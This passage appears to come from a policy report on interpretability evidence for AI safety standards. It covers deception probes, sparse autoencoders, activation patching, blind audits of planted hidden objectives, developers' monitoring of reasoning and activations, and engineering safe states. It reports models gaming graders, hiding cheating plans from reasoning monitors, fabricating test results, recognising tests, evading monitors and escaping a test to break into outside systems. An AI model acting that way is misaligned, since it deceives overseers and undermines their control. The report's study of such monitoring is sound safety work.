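| NIST's four principles | Whoever receives the explanation | The explanation should reflect the system's process |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Users, developers, auditors, regulators and others | Describes methods |
| ETSI TS 104 224 | Laypeople, developers and suppliers | Requires documents and logs; describes methods |
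| IEEE 7001 | Five groups, from users to expert witnesses | Logged reasons for decisions, at a high level for accident investigators |

### Probes and the base-rate problem

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property, such as deception, from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers collect answers known to be honest or deceptive and record the activations behind each one. They fit a weight to every number so that the weighted sum is usually high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones. The probe flags an answer as deceptive when the sum passes a chosen threshold.

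In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on simple examples, such as answers a model gave when told to lie or tell the truth. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception by Meta's Llama 3.3, including hiding insider trading. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this not good enough for a robust defence.

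One reason for caution is that deception may be rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and gives false alarms on 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. A million answers would produce these results:

| | Deceptive answers | Honest answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

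ETSI defines precision as true positives divided by all positives. Here that is 95 / 10,094, or 0.94%, so more than 99% of alarms are false. Checking every alarm at two minutes each would take about 336 hours. In a red-team exercise where one answer in ten was deceptive, 91% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. A developer could truthfully report the 91% and leave a customer expecting far fewer false alarms than they would get.

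The probe is still informative, because an answer that triggers it is about 94 times as likely to be deceptive as an answer picked at random. That could justify a minor response, such as holding a refund until a person approves it, but not an accusation or an automatic shutdown. A second check with the same error rates would raise precision to about 47% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's, but two probes trained on the same examples would probably make many of the same mistakes.

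A standard should not accept overall accuracy as the measure of a probe. In this example, a probe that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the useful one. ETSI recommends precision and recall (the share of real cases caught) but allows designers to name another measure. An evaluation of a monitor for rare events needs both error rates and the assumed frequency of the event.

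A low error rate does not show what the probe has detected. If most of the deceptive examples concern money, the probe may be detecting money rather than deception. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on honest answers about the same subjects. They also need to test it in conditions that differ from its training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones, which matters for agents that work for hours.

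A validated probe supports the claim that a model's activity contains information about deception, and that the probe can read this information with known error rates under known conditions. It doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends following a probe with experiments that change the model's internal state.

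### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can train a probe only for a property they have thought of. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help find others. They address the problem that a single number in a model's activations usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little.

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that learns a large dictionary of "features", each a pattern across the whole list of activations. It rewrites the list as a weighted sum of patterns:

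activations ≈ (strength 1 × pattern 1) + (strength 2 × pattern 2) + …

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so only a few of the thousands or millions available are active for any word. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature, for example as "requests for refunds".

A feature's label is a hypothesis, because the feature may also respond to texts that nobody examined, or fail to respond to some that fit the label. Lan and colleagues give the example of "absorption", in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for words beginning with "s" may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word already represents the information. For the same reason, an auditor who finds a "deception" feature inactive could be misled.

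A convincing label for a feature can also be meaningless. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, and the features scored about as high on automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained networks. Developers who report such scores should therefore also report the score for a network with random weights.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from its own work on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including jailbreaks of kinds absent from the training data. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe limited to one feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data well but did clearly worse than the ordinary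 probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team decided to give this line of research a lower priority.

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, gave a similar result. It compares methods for detecting a concept inside a model and for steering the model towards it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Asking the model in a prompt worked best for steering.

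These tests used known concepts, for which researchers can collect labelled examples and train a probe. Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to label. But the results are a strong argument against a standard that requires sparse autoencoders. If a standard had required them in 2024, when they were fashionable, developers might now be paying for a method that performs worse than a cheaper one.

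### Causal interventions

To find out whether an internal state affects a model's behaviour, researchers can change the state and watch the output. The most common version is activation patching. For the refund agent, researchers could start with two nearly identical complaints. The first contains a hidden instruction to pay €5,000, and the second has a harmless sentence in its place. They record the agent's activations on the first complaint, then run the second and replace the activations of one component, k, with those from the first. Lan and colleagues give the usual score, which in this case is:

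Δ(k) = F(second complaint, with k patched) − F(second complaint)

F measures the behaviour, for example how strongly the agent favours "pay" over "refuse". Suppose F is 3 on the first complaint and −1 on the second, a difference of 4, and patching raises F on the second to 2. Then Δ(k) is 3, so patching this component alone restores three quarters of the difference.

Red teaming left open whether the agent had mishandled one odd phrase or would obey any instruction it read. Patching could help answer this. Researchers would repeat the experiment with many differently worded hidden instructions. If patching the same component restored the payment each time, they would have evidence of a general mechanism, which blocking the original phrase would not fix.

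A high score does not show that the behaviour depends on the component. Researchers also need to disable the component on the first complaint and see whether the agent stops paying, although this test may miss the component's importance if another takes over its function. If they claim to have found a "circuit", a group of components that together produce the behaviour, Lan and colleagues would also require them to check that every component in it is necessary, so that removing any one makes the circuit match the whole model less closely.

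The results also depend on choices that the headline figure doesn't show. Lan and colleagues warn that a badly chosen second prompt can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use and produce a misleading score. Measuring F as a probability instead of a logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) can change which component ranks as most important. A developer could mislead an assessor without inventing any data by trying ten combinations of these choices and publishing only the neatest result.

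Shared benchmarks make it harder to test a method only under conditions that favour it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) scores methods on the same tasks and models. One part tests how well methods locate the circuit behind a behaviour, and another tests whether they can find where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried digit in a sum. On the second part, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw neurons, and a method trained with labelled examples did best. A standard could refer to a benchmark like this without naming a preferred method.

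### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this text is the easiest way to look for bad intentions, but it isn't strictly interpretability because the text is another output of the model. It shows which reasons the model wrote, but further tests are needed to establish whether those reasons determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same questions with and without a hint at the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. An assessor could run this kind of test on any model with visible reasoning.

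Training can make a model's written reasoning even less trustworthy. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to leave the plans out and went on cheating. Developers who use written reasoning as safety evidence should therefore disclose whether they rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning. Those who use probes should disclose whether they trained the model to avoid triggering them, since it may have learned to evade the probes instead of becoming honest.

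Giving a model space to reason can also change what it does. Apollo Research told NIST that, in its work on deception, it worried a scratchpad might lead the model to play a deceptive character, so it repeated the experiment without one. A standard could require the same comparison whenever a developer uses a model's written reasoning to explain a result.

Records of an agent's actions are often better evidence than records of its reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that compliance with legal duties to explain is more likely to depend on reconstructing an agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting its written reasoning. In the shop's case, the log can prove that the agent paid €5,000 a second after reading the complaint, but it can't show why, so it complements the other methods.

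### Blind audits

All these methods are limited as evidence because nobody knows the right answer for a real model. Researchers can work around this by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking people who don't know the objective to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about flaws in the reward models that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. It also learned not to reveal its objective when asked.

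Four teams had three days to investigate. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the one that could only talk to the model did not. The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, conversational attacks and searches of the training data.

The experiment showed that auditors can discover an objective they were not told about. It is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the documents used to train the model to have that objective. Only four teams took part, and they audited a single altered model, so the experiment could not measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

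AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026, tests methods on a larger scale. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and does not disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only let it converse with the model, especially those that use another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's results.

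The difficulty of auditing a model also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2025 result, which used invented documents, and about any success rate from planted objectives. An objective that arose by accident in ordinary training might be harder to find than one planted by either method.

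### Is the field ready for standards?

*Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability, which traces the computations that produce a model's behaviour, could supply evidence for audits, certification and insurance. It also proposes that developers build in access points for auditors from the start. This would make audits easier, but only if auditors can interpret what they find.

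The US House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (June 2026) proposed a non-regulatory centre within NIST. The centre's tasks would include supporting voluntary standards on improving security and reliability, with interpretability among the areas named.

The sceptics can point to two peer-reviewed studies from 2023 and 2024, described by Lan and colleagues, that gave conflicting explanations of how a very small network combined permutations (reorderings of a list). A third study later found that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared because their methods differed. The mathematics of that task is fully known. Errors in explaining a language model would be harder to detect, because nobody has a comparable description of what the model should compute when it answers a customer.

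Immature methods may not fully explain the disagreement. Lan and colleagues cite work suggesting that several circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. If so, an assessor who confirms that one explanation fits has not ruled out others, which might be more worrying.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) includes red teaming in its minimum expectations for developers, but leaves interpretability methods suited to large language models for a future version.

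Lan and colleagues think researchers have enough experience to begin developing standards for experiments. They want minimal guidelines that the research community can revise continuously, modelled partly on a convention in biology that specifies what researchers must report about experiments measuring the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and repeat them. They warn that passing a checklist could create a false sense of rigour, and say that nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tested it in practice.

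This is the most convincing position, because much of the dispute is about what kind of standard to write. The DeepMind results are a good reason not to prescribe a method, and the conflicting studies are a good reason not to certify explanations as true, but developers should still have to report their error rates. Disagreement makes reporting rules more urgent, since the two studies might have been reconciled sooner if their methods had been comparable.

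### What a standard could require now

A reporting standard could apply whenever a developer uses interpretability to support a safety claim, without requiring developers to make such claims. The table shows possible requirements, with illustrative numbers, for a developer who claims that a probe detects when the refund agent lies about a payment.

| Subject | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
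| Claim | The developer shall state what the probe detects, in which version of the model, and which decisions depend on it. | Statement dated before the final test |
| Method | The developer shall describe the training examples, who labelled them, and every design that it tried. | Data description and experiment log |
| Error rates | The developer shall report the share of lies caught and the rate of false alarms, using at least 300 lies and 30,000 honest answers in situations absent from training. | Test records |
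| Base rate | The developer shall report the expected precision if one answer in 100, 1,000 or 10,000 is a lie. | Calculation |
| Comparisons | The developer shall run the same test on a probe trained with shuffled labels and on a language model that reads only the transcript. | Results for all three |
| Causes | A developer who claims to know why the agent lies shall change the internal state in question, on at least two sets of prompts and with two measures of the behaviour. | Results of every combination |
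| Blind check | Auditors shall examine 20 copies of the model, ten of them with planted hidden behaviours, without knowing which. The developer shall report both missed behaviours and false accusations. | Sealed list and auditors' reports |
| Training | The developer shall disclose any use of the probe's output in training, and shall repeat the error-rate test whenever it retrains the model. | Training records |

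The sample sizes follow from the precision a buyer needs. A catch rate of 95% measured on 300 lies has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If one answer in 10,000 is a lie, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be correct. By the rule of three, it takes 30,000 honest answers with no false alarms to show that the rate is probably no higher than that.

Comparing the probe with a model that reads the transcript tests whether access to the internals helps detect lies. If that model catches as many lies with no more false alarms, the developer has little reason to rely on the probe. The blind check includes unaltered copies because an auditor who reported a hidden behaviour in every model would otherwise get a perfect score.

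These requirements have to apply to a company with access to the model's internals. A shop that rents a closed model over the internet can't record the model's activations, so it could not meet them. The model's provider could run the tests and share the results, but the shop would still have to supply realistic examples from its own business, because error rates measured on insider trading examples may not apply to refunds.

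### What a standard could not require

Standards cannot yet require proof that a model has no harmful aims, because no known method can provide it. Researchers have not agreed on how an aim appears in a model's activations. Sparse autoencoders leave part of the activity unexplained, and a harmful mechanism may stay inactive on every input that auditors try. The blind audits show progress in finding planted objectives, but not in ruling out others.

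*Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes a complete account of how agents behave over long tasks as far beyond current capabilities. It says narrower work is feasible in the near term, such as finding the circuits involved in following harmful instructions or suppressing oversight. A standard could therefore require evidence about a specific mechanism under specified conditions.

A developer could still make a limited statement, such as "Auditors with full access to the weights found no hidden objective in this model, and found eight of the ten we planted in copies of it." An assessor can verify every part of that. Even finding all ten would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 26% for planted objectives, and the rate might be higher for objectives that arise naturally. A regulator who wants more assurance will have to get it from limits on what the model can do, because better documentation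 of its internals would not provide it.

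## How developers use interpretability in safety decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI both look for problems that a model's behaviour may not reveal. Anthropic reads the model's activations, while OpenAI mostly reads the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Both released major models in September 2026. Anthropic cited evidence from activations in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI assessed the alignment of GPT-6 Astra from the model's behaviour and written reasoning.

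Two companies' practices don't establish how the rest of the industry, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, decides whether to release a model. Google DeepMind's researchers, for example, have built probes meant for production use in Gemini, but that doesn't show whether the company considered evidence from the model's internals before releasing it.

### What Anthropic looks for inside its models

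Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of that card, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to monitor the model during training. Researchers picked out features for concepts such as deception, distress and test recognition, and a program regularly sampled transcripts and flagged some for review. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, gives the cut-off for flagging as the 99th percentile. A percentile cut-off flags about the same share of transcripts however well the model behaves, so researchers can use it to choose what to read but not to measure how common a problem is.

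Researchers also altered patterns in the model's activations that correspond to emotions in stories. The model took more destructive actions when they strengthened the positive patterns and fewer when they strengthened the negative ones, which few people would have guessed from reading transcripts.

In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Whether a model knows it is misbehaving affects the remedy. If the shop's refund agent breaks a rule because it has misunderstood it, clearer instructions should help, but they may do little if the agent understands the rule and breaks it anyway.

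For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns the activations at one point in a text into a description in ordinary English. An investigator program based on Claude used this tool to read transcripts and looked for differences between the descriptions and what the model had written. Claude sorted the findings into groups, and people reviewed them.

Ten patterns emerged. In one, the model left out a caveat it internally treated as important. In another, it reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action it had apparently already decided on. In a third, it took a major step the user hadn't requested, while representing the user as having approved it.

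In one coding session, for example, the model could not run code. It rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, produced two versions, and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs. The transcript alone showed that no runs had taken place. The tool added evidence about the model's state by describing the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". If that description is right, the model was not confused about what it had done.

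Anthropic concluded that none of the ten patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern. There are several reasons to treat this as modest support for the release:

- The investigator examined transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged. A model that hid its aims behind good behaviour might never have entered the sample.
- All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, and further training may have changed it.
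- The tool writes plausible English and may invent things. *White-Box Interpretability* gives this warning about a similar tool used on Mythos Preview, and adds that Anthropic treated a concept as solid evidence if it appeared consistently at several points in a text. Consistency guards against random errors but not against a bias that affects every description.
- Anthropic gave no rates for the ten patterns, so nobody can tell whether the next model is better or worse.

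In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to anything it found in the model's activations. To check whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic had a model grade 800 transcripts, without looking at internals. Internal evidence could be especially useful for this check, because a model that pretends not to know an answer can produce the same text as one that doesn't know.

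Mythos 5.2's "low" rating in November was again based partly on interpretability, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing, according to Help Net Security.

### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, is the clearest case of researchers changing a model's internals to check a safety result. The model did well in alignment tests but often recognised that it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that in about 13% of cases the model told the tester it had noticed or refused to answer. Anthropic wanted to know how much of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the tests.

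The researchers first compared the model's features at different points in training and found that those for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger. They then found that these features were active during a test that used a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. They also suppressed the features while the model worked through test scenarios, using activation steering, which adds a pattern to the model's activations or subtracts one from them.

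When the features were suppressed, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for part, but not all, of the improvement over those models. It suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, but acknowledged that this was still a problem because the model may not get that reminder in ordinary use.

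Transformer gives the direction of the change and not its size, and the size matters most to anyone deciding whether to release a model. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 10% of scenarios, the new one in 2%, and the new one with the features suppressed in 4%. The share of the improvement that depends on those features is then:

(4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 25%

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,140 runs with the features suppressed and another 1,140 without.

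The experiment also does not show exactly what the researchers removed. A feature that responds to "rationalism and AI safety" may encode part of the model's information about how a safe AI should behave, as well as signs that it is being tested. Suppressing the feature could then make the model behave worse even when it has classified the situation as real. Any strong interference with activations can also damage a model's performance. A useful control would be to suppress unrelated features by the same amount and check whether misbehaviour rises as much. The experiment could also understate the effect, because the model may recognise tests through features that the researchers missed.

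Anthropic has continued this work with similar suppression experiments on a Mythos model, described in Sayhan Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic published a measure based on the model's internals. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

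The 43% excludes transcripts in which the model recognised the test but did nothing differently, because those score 5 or less. The share of tests that the model recognised could therefore be higher. cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the recognition's effect on the model's behaviour. This objection is strong. Suppressing the recognition and running the scenario again would test whether it affected the model's choice, whereas a judge infers this from the transcript.

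The effect may also be harmless in some settings. Digital Applied (2026), a company that analysed the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where models were likely to try to exploit the grader. In 6% of episodes, the model was exploiting the grader. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for instance leading it to add hedges, but did not affect the code.

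### OpenAI's reliance on written reasoning

OpenAI argues for reading a model's reasoning because actions alone can be ambiguous. If a model does badly on a piece of safety research, its actions may not show whether it failed or deliberately held back, but its written reasoning might. OpenAI already depended on this kind of evidence in 2025, when it worked with Apollo Research to train its o3 model against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that the results relied on being able to read and trust the model's reasoning.

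OpenAI has committed to avoiding direct training pressure on that reasoning so that it stays informative, according to Blockchain News (2026). The company also said it would report "controllability" in its system cards, meaning how well a model can change its written reasoning on request. Low controllability is reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning probably can't use it to mislead a monitor.

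The results for GPT-6 Astra were not reassuring. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while obeying an arbitrary rule about their reasoning, such as alternating between capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words), Astra obeyed the rule 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in only 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. Astra also depends less on written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without any, Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under four minutes. The institute noted that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

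OpenAI also measured monitoring directly. A second model reads Astra's reasoning, its actions or both, and answers a question about what Astra did. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. Monitors given only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less. Monitors given only the actions did better. Monitors given both, the type OpenAI uses in its products, generally did worse.

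OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety and security restrictions, that the worst monitoring results came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra did not seem able to hide long chains of reasoning. OpenAI also extended monitoring to outside customers' use of the model with tools.

Part of this argument is circular. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 53% fewer for Astra. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and Astra's was less informative. To illustrate with invented figures, if the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 81 for Sol and 57 for Astra, or 30% fewer. Evidence based on the models' actions is less vulnerable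 to this objection. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard security problems and an opportunity to cheat by attacking a system outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

OpenAI checked whether test recognition explained the fall in flags. When it removed the tasks in which either model had written about being tested, the fall was slightly larger, at 57%. This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5 because the check can't detect recognition that a model doesn't write down.

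Concern about monitoring has affected at least one of OpenAI's decisions. In August 2026 the company said it was pausing some model development, partly to make sure it could monitor the models, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. In the Astra card it promised not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but gave no figure for the limit. Two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than its predecessor at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. Without the figure, outsiders can't tell how close that model came to the limit.

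OpenAI does read activations for another purpose, using classifiers to detect patterns suggesting that a model is about to produce harmful content, such as help with a biological weapon. When a classifier finds such a pattern, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check on the content before blocking the answer or letting it continue. This second check is a good way to handle the base-rate problem because it limits the harm from false alarms. One likely reason for starting with misuse is that people can read the blocked answers and judge whether the classifier was right, which they can't do when a classifier flags a hidden aim.

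The two approaches may be converging. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling their written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Each company therefore has a reason to use the other's method as well as its own.

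### What outsiders can check

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can record its activations, suppress a feature and repeat the developer's experiments. Apollo Research could train its deception probes on Llama 3.3 because Meta had published the weights. But outsiders may still not know what data the developer used, whether it trained the model to avoid triggering a probe, or what its managers knew when they approved the release.

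Outsiders testing a closed model depend on the access the developer grants, and small restrictions can affect the results. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared how often Astra recognised tests with how often the older GPT-5.5 did. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the time was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

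The UK's AI Security Institute had intended to use summaries of a model's reasoning for monitoring in its own tests. OpenAI's public interface provides these summaries instead of the full text, but up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

Access to a model's reasoning also helps investigators after an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit, led an outside investigation. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes him as writing that the investigation would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Future investigators would have less evidence if a developer kept these transcripts only briefly, or if its models stopped writing down their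 reasoning.

People who have no access can still compare documents. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alongside cards from OpenAI and Google. The stated aim of its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* was to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents were, not to test the models. This kind of review can identify missing figures but can't establish whether the published ones are correct.

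A standard could let outsiders test claims about activations without giving them the model's weights. An assessor would write secret scenarios and specify which features to suppress, by how much, and which unrelated features to use as a control. The developer would run the experiment on its own machines while the assessor watched, and return every result. To cheat, the developer would have to falsify records, which is riskier than choosing a flattering example.

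### Facts that a common template would need

Developers need a common template because published figures on whether models recognise when they are being tested are not measured the same way. Each of the five figures below measures something different.

| Model | Figure | What counts as recognition | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 13% | The model tells the tester or refuses to answer | Alignment tests | Transformer |
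| Claude Fable 5 | About 24% | Internal signs of being graded | Coding environments in training | Digital Applied |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Internal signs connected to a specific choice | Audit transcripts | cheema |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | Written reasoning | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% | Written reasoning | Apollo Research's scenarios, at maximum reasoning effort | OpenAI |

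The two figures for Astra differ by a factor of five, although both come from the model's written reasoning. The gap between Astra's 9.6% and Mythos 5.2's 43% may come entirely from the scenarios and the method, so it does not establish that Anthropic's model was far more suspicious.

A template would have to cover the same facts for every developer. The next table lists the main facts, with what Anthropic supplied in its section on the internals of Mythos 5.1 and what OpenAI supplied on monitoring Astra.

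| Fact | Anthropic, from activations | OpenAI, from written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Does the model's internal state differ from what it writes? | Can a monitor tell what the model did? |
| The version examined | An early snapshot | Astra, at several levels of reasoning effort |
| The sample | Transcripts already flagged as concerning; no total | Named sets of tests |
| The method's errors | No error rates | One score that combines missed cases and false alarms |
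| The result | Ten patterns, without rates | Scores for each type of monitor, compared with the previous model |
| The effect on behaviour | Not measured | Shorter reasoning in one test when the model knew of a monitor |
| The effect on the decision | No significant concern found | Released; no figure for the limit on further decline |

The template should also include the disclosure about training, because any claim based on probes or written reasoning needs it. OpenAI partly provided this disclosure when it wrote that it was "fairly confident" that there had been no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning.

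OpenAI's answers are easier to compare across models because they include scores. But Anthropic's method can detect things that a model never writes down, and a template that accepted only scores might discourage developers from using it. The template should therefore accept individual examples if the developer also states how many transcripts it searched and how it chose them.

The last row would probably change developers' conduct most. OpenAI could fill its gap with one sentence, such as "We will not release a model if our full monitor catches less than 80% of the sabotage in this set of tests." Anthropic could set a limit on how much misbehaviour may rise when researchers suppress a model's recognition of tests. Either company might choose a lenient figure, but outsiders could criticise it and an assessor could check whether the company had kept to it.

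## Safe states and shutdown in engineering standards

Red teaming and interpretability can both miss faults, so an AI system also needs a safe way to fail. Engineers who build lifts, railways and chemical plants have worked on this problem for decades. Their standards specify what must happen after a fault, how quickly, and how often the protection itself may fail. Much of this applies to AI, although the failure rates mostly do not.

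### From hazard to safe state

Safety engineers start with hazard analysis. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a definition taken from the older safety standard IEC 61508. Engineers list the hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm from each, and decide which risks are too high to accept. For each of these risks, they specify a safety function, which brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there.

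One hazard in a lift is a car that descends too fast. A device called a governor measures the speed and, above a set limit, triggers brakes that grip the guide rails. The safe state is a stationary car. The passengers may be stuck between floors, but they are unhurt.

The safety function also has to act before the harm occurs:

detection time + time to reach the safe state < time from fault to harm

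Suppose a robot arm stops half a second after a person crosses a line on the floor. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the line must be more than 0.8 metres from anywhere the arm can reach. Software can check such limits continuously. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse in which a monitoring program checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator.

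Engineers can test fault detection by introducing faults on purpose. In another case that Farrell and colleagues describe, researchers did this to a robot arm for capturing space debris, and monitoring programs detected the faults. The researchers also found that the physical arm could not fully meet some requirements that it seemed to meet in simulation. A standard could easily require this kind of test, because an assessor can count the faults detected and measure how long detection took.

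Definitions of a safe state differ. ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines it as a state that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". Taken literally, this excludes a stopped lift, because trapping passengers is an unwanted consequence. IEC 61508 is more practical because it defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which allows engineers to accept a small harm to avoid a large one. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) likewise calls it a misconception that a system is either safe or unsafe.

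TS 8200 is more helpful on the difference between safety and success. In its example, an AI system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will not repay. The system has failed at its task, but ISO/IEC do not consider its state unsafe. The applicant might disagree with that classification, so a developer should also state whose losses count. A system can also do exactly what its designers specified and still hurt someone.

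### Stopping and carrying on

A lift is fail-safe because it can stop almost anywhere without hurting anyone. An aircraft can't safely stop in flight, so its designers make it fail-operational, meaning its essential functions continue after a fault. It carries spare engines, control systems and computers, and can still reach a runway if one of them fails. NASA's *HR-39*, a rule for crewed spacecraft, applies the same principle to communications. If losing a function would be catastrophic, the spacecraft must be able to perform that function without contact with Earth.

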